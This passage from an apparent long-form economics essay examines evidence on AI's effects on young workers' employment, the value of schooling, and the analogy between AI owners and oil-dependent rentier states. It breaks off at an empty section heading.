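The best-known evidence on employment comes from the payroll company ADP, whose records Brynjolfsson and colleagues used to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could automate their tasks, then tracked employment from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026.

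There were no widespread job losses in the sample. Employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (89 instead of 110, from a starting level of 100). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

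The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because they dismissed more of them. Base pay has hardly changed, though the data leave out bonuses and shares. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that pay may have stayed flat because AI is taking over both the expert and the routine parts of these jobs, which would push pay in opposite directions, or because employers are slow to adjust it.

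The type of AI use also seems to matter. Anthropic classifies requests to its Claude models by whether the AI does a task for the user or helps the user do it. Young people's employment grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation by which an occupation's AI use leaned further towards doing tasks for users. Employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster in occupations where AI was used more to help users do tasks.

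One possible explanation is that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks, and complements tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice and from mentors. Occupations that rely on codified knowledge have had weaker growth in entry-level jobs, while those that rely on tacit knowledge have had faster growth for experienced workers. If this explanation is right, AI replaces the kind of knowledge that schools mostly teach.

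### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Jobs exposed to AI differ from other jobs in many ways, and some of those differences could explain the gap. To test this, Brynjolfsson's team compared young workers' employment growth in the most and least exposed groups of occupations, accounting for several other characteristics. The comparison uses firms with records back to 2018. An estimate at least twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance.

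| What the estimate takes into account | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap and remote work only a little. Education explains about half, and the rest could be due to chance. This could mean that something else hurt young graduates, such as poorer learning during the pandemic, and that AI is being wrongly blamed. But AI may also be hurting graduates because it can do what they learned, in which case controlling for education hides part of its effect.

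The pandemic also complicates the comparison. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others up to mid-2020, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss had reversed the earlier gain by November 2022, but the decline continued for more than three years afterwards, so a return to normal can't explain all of it.

ADP's clients also tend to be larger than typical employers and to employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the employment gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13 points in the ADP data but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen note in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that this difference is concentrated in education, health care and public administration. They also acknowledge that estimates accounting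 for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

Other researchers disagree about the cause. Lambert and Schindler studied online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that the link between AI exposure and employment weakens considerably once they account for remote work. Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. The payroll team calls its results descriptive and doesn't claim that AI caused them. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, but 19% is a poor estimate of the nationwide reduction.

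### Graduate unemployment and pay

If employers had stopped wanting educated beginners altogether, many new graduates should be out of work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such unemployment in the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in school. This group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers.

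One analysis found no significant rise in unemployment among young graduates, either over time or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. The official rate excludes graduates who want a job but aren't actively looking. Including them adds nearly two percentage points, but there is still no significant rise in 2026.

These results can be consistent with the payroll study. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and becomes a shop manager counts as employed, but not in the exposed occupation. The survey also covers far fewer people than ADP's records, so it could miss a modest increase in unemployment.

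College graduates still earn much more than workers without degrees. Chalkbeat reports that this percentage gap, called the college wage premium, rose steadily until the early 2000s and has recently stopped growing, but remains historically high. Most of these graduates began work long before ChatGPT, so the premium would fall slowly if employers lost interest in new graduates.

The college wage premium can rise even when all workers' pay falls. Suppose graduates earn 160 and others earn 100, a premium of 60%. If AI cuts graduates' pay to 144 and others' pay to 80, the premium rises to 80%. The pay gap also grows from 60 to 64, so an 18-year-old would have a slightly stronger reason to go to college, even though workers as a whole would be worth less to employers.

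### Do beginners or experts gain more from AI?

In studies of how well people work with AI, the less skilled often gain most. Chalkbeat describes a study in which more and less educated people did a work-like problem-solving exercise. The more educated group did much better without AI, but its lead shrank substantially when both groups could use it. In a 2023 study of a firm's support agents, Brynjolfsson and others found that AI helped the less skilled agents most and made little difference to the best ones.

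The finding that AI helps beginners most is consistent with firms hiring fewer of them, because the experiments measure how much a person can do with AI, not how many people a firm then needs. If AI lets each beginner handle 25% more enquiries, eight can do the work that ten did before, and the firm has a reason to hire fewer unless lower costs bring in enough new customers. A smaller gap between beginners and experts also gives the firm less reason to pay extra for expertise.

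Junior staff have traditionally learned the job by doing routine work that a senior colleague can check. AI can now do some of that work by itself, and where it does, a firm may not need the beginner. A firm that hires fewer juniors saves money immediately, but somebody has to train the experienced people it will need in ten years. This is the free-rider problem again, and AI makes it worse because a firm gets less useful work from its trainees.

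The payroll figures don't measure training, so employers may be training the staff they do hire as much as before. But a young person who never gets a first job can't learn from it, and school is a poor substitute for that kind of practice.

### Why workers' falling share of income does not settle the matter

American workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. Gross domestic income is everything people and firms earn from producing the country's output, including profits and rents. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half. Workers' share can shrink even while their pay rises, if profits grow faster.

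Labour's share of US income began to fall long before ChatGPT. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. Barr used a different measure, which stood at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. New York Fed economists found that the fall since the pandemic resembles those around earlier recessions, according to S&P Global (2026). The return on capital is also unusually high, but a JPMorgan economist quoted in Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) said the jump came around the pandemic.

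Technology has probably contributed to the decline in labor's share of income. In the Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026), Garga and Olivei find that technological change explains some of the recent fall across industries. They find less evidence that firms gained market power for other reasons. But technology includes much more than AI, and firms were automating work long before language models became useful.

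Part of the recent fall in labour's share may simply reflect how it is measured. Customs duties count towards the value of what businesses produce, but the money goes to the government. When duties rise sharply, as they recently have in the United States, labour's measured share falls even if owners gain nothing. The economist Joel Prakken corrects for this and finds no decline in labour's share since ChatGPT appeared.

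The loss of entry-level jobs is also too small to explain much of a change in labour's share. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in the exposed occupations. Even if AI caused the whole gap and none of the missing workers found another job, the loss would be only about 1% of all jobs and a smaller part of all pay. Labour's share would fall by around half a percentage point at most.

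The labour share also doesn't measure the value of skill in particular. It combines the pay of all workers, from surgeons to cleaners, so it could fall even while skilled workers became more valuable to owners and unskilled workers became less valuable. AI could also lower the share by raising profits without replacing anyone, for instance at firms that make chips for new data centres.

### The case that schooling will become more valuable

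The economist Eric Hanushek (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to make good schooling worth more. He thinks people misunderstand why education pays. Besides particular subjects, school teaches people to solve problems, work steadily and learn new things, and these abilities are most useful when work is changing. He argues that this is why the fast-changing American economy has rewarded skill, and penalized the lack of it, more than almost any other rich economy.

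Hanushek expects AI to increase the reward for being able to adapt, because it will bring new products and new ways of working. The most skilled people will create many of these changes and adjust to the rest, while people with poor schooling will struggle. In his words, "AI will complement high skills and substitute for low skills". Pay will rise for highly skilled people and drift down for those with low skills. A well-educated person who loses one job is better placed to learn another, so examples of white-collar jobs in decline don't refute this.

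Hanushek is also sceptical of steering young people from college into trades that seem safe from AI. Machines may take over welding and long-distance trucking, and somebody trained only for such a job would then have little else to offer. College graduates have earned substantially more for decades. Hanushek thinks the greater danger is that schools are getting worse. American students' learning has been declining for more than ten years. If skills are worth what they have been in the past, today's average student will earn 8% less over a lifetime than one educated a decade earlier.

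Some of the payroll evidence supports this view. In occupations where few workers have degrees, employment differs by AI exposure for workers up to age 30, not just for the youngest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience may protect workers without degrees less than it protects graduates. Older workers in exposed occupations, many of them highly educated, have kept their jobs.

The weak hiring of young people in those same occupations is harder for Hanushek to explain. If AI mainly replaced low skills, the least educated beginners should be doing worst, but exposed jobs are more likely to require a degree. Hanushek could reasonably reply that a few years of slow hiring are weak evidence about a forty-year career. But the prediction then rests mostly on how earlier technologies worked, and those technologies could not also learn the worker's new job. If AI adapts to new work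 faster than people do, human adaptability may become less valuable.

Hanushek's argument is also about the value of schooling to the pupil. Even if he is right, owners may gain little, because skilled workers in the extended model keep the return on their own schooling.

### Schools that teach the wrong skills

Schooling could also lose value because schools choose the wrong skills to teach. Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence*, models a school that divides pupils' time between routine skills that are easy to check, such as basic coding, and more open-ended ones, such as negotiation or critical thinking. AI makes the routine skills easier to teach, but it also does the work that uses them, so their wages fall.

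In the model, a "naive" planner accounts for the better lessons but values each skill at its old wage. An "informed" planner knows how wages will change. Both start with the same timetable, but as AI spreads, the naive planner gives the routine skill more time and the informed planner gives it less.

Suppose a school splits ten hours a week between two skills, pupils' ability in each skill grows with the square root of the time they spend on it, and both skills pay the same at first. Each planner gives each skill five hours. AI then makes lessons in the routine skill 50% more effective and halves its wage. The naive planner now gives the routine skill 6.9 hours, while the informed planner gives it 3.6. At the new wages, the naive planner's pupils earn about 6% less than the informed planner's.

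The result depends on the routine skill's wage falling far enough. If it fell by less than a third in this example, the better lessons would outweigh the lower pay, and the informed planner would teach more of the skill too. Peterson assumes that the fall in wages is the stronger effect.

Peterson's evidence that AI is best at teaching the skills it can replace is thin. Twenty educators rated how much AI would help teach various skills, and Peterson compared their ratings of 90 skills with an index, built using language models, of how easily AI will replace each one. In roughly seven out of ten pairs of skills, the skill with the higher teaching rating also scored as more replaceable. But the educators were a convenience sample, and the index measures expectations about AI, not what has happened to any job.

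Pupils may also lose persistence, which the school doesn't measure. Peterson suggests that they develop it by struggling with hard problems, and that AI tutors are designed to reduce the struggle. A school that cares only about test results would count that as progress. Even if planners predicted every wage correctly, the school would teach too little persistence if nobody rewarded it for doing so.

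Peterson and Hanushek can both be right, because in Peterson's model schooling could disappoint people even while skill remained valuable. The open-ended skill never loses value in that model, so a school that taught it well would greatly benefit its pupils.

### Some skills or skill in general?

When the grocer's van got satellite navigation, knowing the streets became much less valuable, though driving skill kept most of its value. The second step of the argument requires AI to go much further, either by reducing the value of nearly everything people can learn or by taking over new skills about as fast as people acquire them.

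The evidence so far suggests that demand has fallen for some skills, mainly the codified ones that beginners bring to office work, but it does not show a fall in demand for skill overall. Experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI are still employed, graduates still earn much more than non-graduates, and new graduates are not unusually likely to be unemployed. However, most of the data stop in mid-2026, and AI is improving quickly.

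It would help to know where the young people missing from AI-exposed jobs have gone. If they are in other jobs that pay as much and require as much education, demand has moved from some skills to others. If they are mostly in jobs they could have had at 16, schooling itself has lost value.

Researchers can also test Hanushek's view. If it is right, the pay gap between new workers who learned more at school and those who learned less should be wider than it was ten years ago. If AI replaces skill in general, the gap should shrink instead. Researchers would also need to look at what each group earns, since the gap can grow while everyone's pay falls.

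Another way to test whether tacit knowledge protects workers is to see whether the employment gap spreads to people of 30, and later 40, as AI improves. If it does, their experience will have protected them for only a few years.

Skilled workers could be paid well even if owners didn't benefit from there being more of them. Where firms that use a lot of AI choose to invest would be better evidence. If they still pay more to operate where the whole workforce is well educated, other people's schooling is probably still making their capital more profitable.

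## Do governments that live off oil and minerals neglect schooling?

Some rulers already get most of their money without needing skilled citizens. Their governments, called rentier states, get it from a resource such as oil and raise little by taxing people's work. If the owners of AI will neglect people who don't make them richer, we would expect rulers of oil states to have done the same for decades.

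Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine base their argument about AI on this comparison in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Their title echoes the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies.

### From oil money to AI money

Drago and Laine think that states and companies look after ordinary people because those people make them money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten their power, through elections or revolt. A state with a varied economy taxes what its citizens earn, so it gains from schools, roads and reliable courts. But a ruler with an oilfield needs only enough roads and workers to get the oil to port.

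Drago and Laine argue that AI that could replace workers would be more like oil than like the steam engine, because it takes a huge amount of capital and a few AI companies, their suppliers and their home states would control it. Governments would come to live on taxes from these companies. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, and Drago and Laine suggest watching whether tax revenues start to look like those of oil states. They grant that parents may well still want human teachers, but argue that nobody with money will have an incentive to fund the schools.

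The argument assumes that AI and robots can do nearly all work, that a few organisations keep control of them, and that those in power respond almost only to money and threats. Evidence from oil states can test only the last assumption, and only imperfectly, because oil and AI weaken the motive for schooling in different ways.

Suppose a year of secondary school costs the state $5,000 per pupil and raises the pupil's later pay by $1,000 a year for 40 years. If the state taxes pay at 30%, it gets back $12,000, ignoring interest. Finding oil doesn't change that return, so even a ruler who cares only about money should still want to fund the schooling. But if AI cut the gain in pay to $200 a year, the state would get back only $2,400 and lose money.

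An oil ruler who neglects schools must therefore have some further reason. Oil may have crowded out the jobs in which skill raises wages, or the ruler may not tax wages at all. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, add that such rulers may not want the political effects of a more modern society. AI could remove the motive to fund schooling even if none of these reasons applies. So if oil rulers do fund schools, that is only weak reassurance about the owners of AI.

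### Dependence and abundance

The best-known evidence of neglect comes from *Natural Resources, Education and Economic Development* (Gylfason, 2000). Gylfason measured each country's natural capital, such as oil and minerals, as a share of its total wealth, which also includes machines, buildings and people's skills. Countries where this share was larger did worse on three measures of education between 1980 and 1997.

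| Measure of education | Countries compared | Difference when natural capital's share is 10 points higher | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public spending on education | 90 | About 0.6% of national income less | −0.32 |
| Years of schooling a girl can expect | 52 | 2 years fewer | −0.57 |
| Secondary enrolment | 91 | 20 percentage points lower | −0.66 |

Gylfason suggests that governments confident in their natural wealth may forget to develop their people. But part of the link between natural wealth and weak schooling comes from measuring natural capital as a share of a country's total wealth. When a country educates its people, its human capital grows, so natural capital's share falls even if its oil has not changed. Gylfason recognises this bias but thinks it is small, because other measures, such as raw materials' share of exports, give similar results. Those measures have much the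 same problem, since a country with educated workers probably has more factories and offices, and so relies less on raw materials.

Poor countries also tend to have larger natural-capital shares, and they have fewer schools for many reasons. When Gylfason accounts for countries' income in 1965, the difference in secondary enrolment falls from 20 points to about 9, which is still large.

Researchers distinguish resource dependence (the share of an economy or its wealth that comes from resources) from resource abundance (the amount of resources per person). Suppose two countries each earn $2,000 per person from oil. One earns another $2,000 per person from everything else, and the other earns another $18,000. Oil is equally abundant in both, but it provides half of the first country's income and a tenth of the second's. The second country almost certainly has better schools, and those schools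 are probably one reason it earns so much from other work. A researcher studying dependence could easily blame the first country's poor schools on its oil.

Studies of resource abundance often reach the opposite conclusion. *Natural Resource Abundance and Human Capital Accumulation* (Stijns, 2001) used data on 102 countries from 1970 to 1999 and found that countries with more mineral wealth had clearly more human capital. The result held among countries at similar levels of development, and after allowing for the possibility that educated countries find and exploit more of their minerals. *Mineral wealth and human capital accumulation* (Stijns, 2009) found that moving from the bottom quarter of countries to the top quarter in underground wealth per person was associated with about 12% less illiteracy among women.

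Stijns also estimates that an extra dollar of resource income raises education spending by five cents a year. By Gylfason's figures, the average country spent almost 5% of its national income on education in 1997. So if the extra dollar arrives every year, governments treated resource income much like any other income, neither neglecting schools nor giving them special priority.

The findings also depend on which measure of education a study uses. Suppose a country has an income of 100 and spends 5 on schools. Oil then adds 50 to its income, and the government adds 1 to the school budget. Schools have a fifth more money, but their share of income has fallen from 5% to 4%. Two researchers could then correctly report different effects, one that oil raised school spending and the other that it made schooling a lower priority.

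In *Is there a Natural Resource Curse on Education Spending?*, Cockx and Francken found that between 1995 and 2009, countries that depended more on natural resources spent a smaller share of national income on public education, even after accounting for income, foreign aid and the age of the population. Part of the effect came from governments becoming less accountable, and part from the decline of industries that employ skilled workers. The overall effect came mainly from "point-source" resources, such as oil and minerals, which are extracted in a few places. A small group can control an oilfield more easily than it can control thousands of farms, and data centres look more like oilfields in this respect.

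More recent figures on spending per pupil don't show neglect. Farzanegan and Thum (2017), in *More Oil, Less Education Quality?*, averaged spending from 2006 to 2015 in about a hundred countries. Among countries with similar incomes, population growth and quality of institutions, those that got 10 percentage points more of their GDP from oil spent about 23% more per secondary pupil. Without adjusting for institutions, they found no clear difference at secondary level. Farzanegan and Thum conclude that the underspending Gylfason found is no longer present.

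Most studies nevertheless find that natural resources harm education and health, while a "small to sizeable minority" find mixed or good effects, according to Mousavi and Clark's 2021 literature survey, *The effects of natural resources on human capital accumulation*. In sub-Saharan Africa, ECDPM's *From mines and wells to well-built minds* reports that children in resource-rich countries are less likely to attend school, and more likely to die in infancy, than children in other countries with similar national income. This means that a dollar of oil income does less for children than a dollar earned in other ways. It doesn't prove that those children would be better off without oil, because oil also raises national income.

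### When a country strikes oil

Studying oil discoveries avoids some of these problems. Governments can choose to explore, but not the year they find a giant oilfield, so comparing spending before and after a discovery should show what oil changes. Okada and Samreth (2019), in *Oil Bonanza and the Composition of Government Expenditure*, made this comparison for 148 countries between 1972 and 2008, counting fields with at least 500 million barrels. They found no significant average effect on education spending as a share of GDP, but an increase in defence spending.

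In a later version with 168 countries, Okada and Samreth (2021) reported that discoveries reduced spending on education and defence and increased spending on health and social protection. The defence result reversed when 20 countries were added, so neither version is strong evidence about schools.

The results also vary with how democratic a country is. In the 2019 version, discoveries tended to raise health and education spending in less democratic countries and lower it in more democratic ones, perhaps because autocrats wanted to appease the public. Endrikat (2017), who studied resource dependence instead of discoveries, found that autocracies living off resources spent less on education, with slight evidence that they spent more on social protection. That would fit the later version of Okada and Samreth's study, and one might expect it from rulers who want people to be content but have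 little use for their skills.

Within countries, oil money has often helped schools. Local oil booms raised spending on public education in the American South in the first half of the twentieth century, including spending on Black children, according to LSE Business Review (2018). VoxDev reports that in Ecuadorian municipalities that received oil royalties, more pupils finished primary and secondary school, but fewer went on to university because the oil money had created better-paid jobs. Low university enrolment in an oil region can therefore reflect students' choices as well as officials' neglect. AI that replaces workers would be unlikely to create better jobs that draw students away from university, but it might give them less reason to go.

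### Norway, Nigeria, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway is the usual example of a country that handled oil well. Its oil is common property by law. Gylfason reports that the government took about 80% of the profit through taxes and fees and invested it abroad. The share of young people going to college or university rose from 26% in 1980 to 62% in 1997, although he doubts whether the quality of teaching kept up.

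Drago and Laine accept that Norway escaped the resource curse, but they think few countries could copy it. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a capable civil service with little corruption before it found oil. They cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage. Drago and Laine also put oil's share of Norwegian state revenue at only about 30%. The government still needed a productive population to supply most of the rest, so its example doesn't show how a democracy would treat people whose work brought in almost nothing.

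Oil has provided 70–85% of the Nigerian government's revenue since the 1970s, according to figures that Okada and Samreth cite. Nigeria was among the countries where public spending on education fell as low as 1% of national income in the 1990s, but so was Haiti, which had no oil wealth. Botswana, which relied on diamond revenue, spent between 8% and 10%, one of the highest shares in the world.

Drago and Laine take a closer comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, from Eibl and Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. Both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, the sultan expanded public services quickly, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, a small circle around the president kept the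 oil money, and child deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

Although these figures measure health rather than schooling, they make it hard to argue that resource income alone determines how a ruler treats people. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to threats to the regime. They expect oil rulers to keep the money for themselves and a few allies by default, but to build a welfare state when they face a credible threat of revolt, as most of the Gulf monarchies did.

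Drago and Laine object to relying on this for three reasons: the ruler's underlying incentive to neglect people remains, he could later return to repression, and AI could make revolt hopeless by detecting plots early and supplying armed drones. The second objection looks weak given Oman's record, since the concession there lasted forty years, long enough to cover a whole generation's childhood. The third is more serious because Oman's sultan had no such technology.

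### Gulf citizens and migrant workers

The Gulf monarchies have many schools, but their pupils learn less than pupils in other countries at a similar income. Farzanegan and Thum use an index by the economist Kaarsen, which draws on international mathematics and science tests to estimate how much pupils learn in a year of school compared with a year in the United States. In their sample, the index ranges from 0.25 in Yemen to 1.36 in Singapore. Kaarsen singled out Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait and Oman for combining high output per worker with low education quality. Farzanegan and Thum found that pupils in countries more dependent on oil did worse on tests, even after accounting for spending per pupil.

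They think the labour market is one reason. Over 60% of working citizens in the Gulf had public-sector jobs, according to a 2011 study they cite, and in Kuwait and Qatar the figure was close to 90%. Governments often handed out these jobs to share the oil money and prevent unrest. Some also set quotas for citizens in private firms, and some firms met them by paying people who did no work. One estimate from 2015, which seems very high, was that more than 80% of Emirati citizens in private employment were paid this way. Students who expect a government or quota job have good reason to get a diploma but little reason to learn subjects such as algebra.

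Rulers can thus pay for schools without needing what pupils learn in them. For citizens, schooling is partly a way to get a share of the oil money. The employers' motive in Galor and Moav's theory is largely missing, and learning has suffered, although enrolment looks healthy.

Gulf economies still need skilled people, and they hire many of them from abroad. In 2010–11, about 90% of teachers in boys' public schools in the United Arab Emirates were Arabs from other countries. Most came from Syria, Egypt and Jordan, so the UAE had presumably not paid for their education. Galor and Moav's model does not include hiring from abroad, which lets owners benefit from skilled workers without supporting a school tax.

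The migrants did useful work but were treated worse than citizens. Farzanegan and Thum report that foreign teachers in the Emirates earned less than Emirati ones, worked on one-year contracts and had few opportunities for training or promotion. A citizen with an invented job could be better off than the foreigner who taught the citizen's children. Treatment depended on belonging to the group whose support the ruler wanted. Evidently, people whose work nobody needs can keep a claim on a state's income for decades, but only if they belong to that group.

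### Where AI differs from oil

AI could replace the foreign engineers and teachers that Gulf states now hire, as well as many of the local people who keep the state running. Even in Equatorial Guinea, where the state hardly exists outside the security services, the president needs soldiers and has to keep them loyal. Drago and Laine expect AI and robots to replace people in the army and the civil service as well as in the economy. If they are right, rulers could safely neglect even the small groups that today's worst oil regimes look after.

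Oil states also depend on prosperous customers abroad. Oil is valuable because those customers drive to work, heat their homes and buy things from factories. If AI replaced workers everywhere, they would have less to spend. Drago and Laine reply that companies and states could trade land, energy, computing power and robots with each other, and that much of the economy could go on without ordinary consumers. That is possible in principle, but no oil state has ever had to do without those consumers.

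AI profits may also be harder to tax than oil profits. Norway could take 80% of the profits from its oil partly because companies couldn't move the oil fields. An AI company can replace office workers in Lagos from a data centre on another continent and book its profits in a third country. Nigeria would then lose the taxes those workers paid and might collect very little from the company. Only a few governments might have AI income to share or hoard as oil states do, and Drago and Laine worry that even those would hesitate to tax it heavily for fear of falling behind rival states.

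Some readers of an earlier version of the essay objected that AI isn't a resource. An oilfield keeps its value if the owner does nothing, but an AI company has to keep spending on better models or lose its customers. Drago replied that he was comparing the incentives, not claiming that AI would behave like oil. His reply is sound for owners, because in the extended model they stop wanting schools even though AI earns no more than any other capital. It works less well for governments, because strong competition might leave AI companies without the large profits that a state could live on.

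Another objection is that many oil states that neglect schooling were poor and badly governed before they found oil. Closing a school that parents, teachers and voters already rely on is much harder than never building one. The research on democracy and oil discoveries supports this objection, and suggests that rich democracies start from a better position than Equatorial Guinea did. Drago and Laine largely agree that democracy could protect people, but they are less confident that it will last. They point out that by 2024 global freedom had declined for nineteen years in a row.

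Oil will also run out or lose its market, and rulers know it. Saudi Arabia is trying to build up other industries through its Vision 2030 plan, and Drago and Laine connect this with the country's recent attempts to reform its treatment of women, whose work a more varied economy can use. The owners of AI would have no such reason to prepare for needing people again.

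## What other reasons would AI owners have to fund human capability?

Gulf rulers paid for schools without needing what pupils learned in them, so profit from skilled workers isn't the only possible reason to fund schools. AI owners might have other reasons too. To replace the profit motive, another reason would have to still hold when AI does skilled work, apply to most of the population, and justify funding more than a narrow skill.

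### People who check AI's work

Owners might still need people to check what AI does. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that as AI makes work cheap to do, people who can tell whether it was done properly become the scarce input. An AI system might produce ten thousand diagnoses overnight, but somebody has to find the wrong ones and take responsibility for the rest.

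In their model, a firm can safely automate a task if AI costs less than a worker's wage and checking the result costs less than the firm is willing to spend on checking. The cost of checking is

cost of checking = w × t / S

Here S is the checker's experience, w is the wage a checker with that experience earns, and t is how long it takes to learn whether the work was good. A reader can judge a chatbot's answer in seconds, but a company may not know for years whether its strategy was sound. More experienced checkers work faster, but their pay can rise more than their speed. If someone with twice the experience works twice as fast but earns three times as much, each check costs 50% more. Computing power keeps making automation cheaper, while people take years to gain experience, so AI can do more and more work that nobody can afford to check.

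People learn to check work mainly by doing it. A junior lawyer who has drafted a hundred contracts notices when the hundred and first is missing a clause. Catalini and colleagues describe this with the formula

new expertise = δ × E^γ × P^(1−γ)

E is time spent in education, P is time spent practising, δ is how fast people learn, and γ is how much theory matters compared with practice. If theory and practice matter equally (γ = 1/2) and firms give three quarters of junior work to AI, new expertise falls by half, and people would need four times as much education to make up for it. If practice stops completely, education produces no new expertise. Meanwhile, experts retire and existing knowledge goes out of date. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop", and the recent fall in hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI is consistent with it.

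Simulations could replace some of the lost practice, much as pilots train in simulators. But juniors used to earn a wage while they learned, and now somebody would have to pay for them to practise. Each firm would leave that to the others because of the free-rider problem. Simulation is also limited because AI can learn any task that a simulation reproduces perfectly.

Today millions of people check AI's work, since anyone who uses it at their job has to decide whether to trust the answer. Catalini and colleagues expect checking to become much more concentrated, with firms checking samples instead of everything and the best experts clustering in a few companies rich enough to insure AI's work against failure. Suppose AI makes 10 million medical decisions a day and a doctor can check 100 a day. Hospitals would need 1,000 doctors to check one decision in a hundred, but 100,000 if the law required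 a doctor to check every decision.

The number of checkers therefore depends heavily on the law. In the model, a firm that pays little for its mistakes spends little on checking and leaves other people to bear the risk. Strict liability would make checkers more valuable to owners. The number of people in training could also be much larger than the number of checkers, because not every trainee becomes a good checker. If one in ten did, 100,000 doctors working as checkers would require a million trainees. If law, engineering and finance had similar rules, owners' need for checkers could support millions of people. Without such rules, a few thousand in each profession seems more likely.

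Better AI could also shrink the demand. Some results, such as the mathematical proofs Catalini and colleagues cite, are easy to check even if they were hard to produce. Firms can also use one AI system to check another, though Catalini and colleagues warn that both may miss the same errors. They assume in their model that this problem is severe, but owners could reduce it by using systems built in different ways.

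Checkers also help to replace themselves, because an expert's corrections to one AI system can become training data for the next. Experts as a group would gain by withholding what they know, but each can earn good money by sharing it, so Catalini and colleagues expect them to keep sharing.

Needing people to check AI would give owners a reason to fund independent judgement, which few of the other motives do. But it gives them no reason to teach that judgement to people who will never check anything for them, and a company might even prefer customers who trust its AI.

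Catalini and colleagues expect some buyers to want human work for its own sake, such as live theatre, handmade goods or another person's full attention. Such work could employ many people, but part of its appeal is that it is scarce, so owners who enjoy it have no obvious reason to teach it to everyone.

### Customers

Owners also need somebody to buy what their machines make. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, Saint-Paul (2025) models an economy in which AI destroys the middle class and some owners lose their customers as a result.

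People in this model buy one unit of each good in a fixed order, starting with necessities, until their money runs out. For each good, one owner controls a modern production method that is cheap per unit but needs a fixed staff of skilled workers, so it pays only if enough people buy the good. Any single owner gains by replacing that staff with AI, but once all owners do, nobody earns anything extra for skill, and workers can afford only the first goods in the order.

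Suppose each worker is left with an income of 10, and every good sells for 1 and costs 0.5 to make. Workers buy the first ten goods, and the owner of each good earns 0.5 per worker. The owner of the twelfth good sells nothing. The government could tax profits at one third and pay the money out as a basic income. Each worker would then receive another 2 and could buy twelve goods.

| | No tax | Tax of one third |
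|---|---|---|
| Worker's income | 10 | 12 |
| Profit on each of goods 1 to 10 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Profit on each of goods 11 and 12 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Total profit per worker | 5 | 4 |

The owners of the eleventh and twelfth goods want the tax, but owners as a group lose from it. Saint-Paul finds that the outcome depends on how owners influence the government. If one owner of a less basic good set policy, they would usually choose AI with a basic income. If the state couldn't collect enough tax to fund the basic income, they might prefer to block AI and keep the skilled jobs. But if owners compete by paying politicians, the producers of necessities outbid the rest and the basic income falls to zero.

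Producers of necessities may instead pay to block AI if they expect high taxes under it. Producers of luxuries may also pay enough to block it if they value staying in business for its own sake, as the founder of a family firm might.

Owners could reply that they don't need ordinary customers because they can produce for one another, as Drago and Laine suggested. Saint-Paul largely rules this out by assuming that owners are so few that their purchases hardly matter, and that fixed costs remain just high enough to make serving them alone unprofitable. But if AI removes most of a factory's fixed costs, producing small numbers of goods for rich buyers should become easier.

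Owners buy machines, land and energy as well as consumer goods. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Much of that money goes to other companies that make chips or build data centres. For now, the investment still depends on ordinary customers. Amazon sells to shoppers, and Meta sells advertisements to companies that want to reach them. Owners could eventually trade mainly with each other, but today's technology companies would lose a great deal of money during the transition.

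So owners have some reason to want ordinary people to have money. But each would prefer that the others provide it, because a worker can spend a basic income on anybody's products.

Customers need income, but they can get it without skills that employers want. In Saint-Paul's model, people stop acquiring skills once AI arrives because skills no longer raise their pay. A basic income might help parents buy lessons for their children, but owners would profit just as much if the parents bought furniture instead. Blocking AI is the only policy in the model that keeps people learning, because it preserves the jobs they learn for.

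### Unrest and foreign rivals

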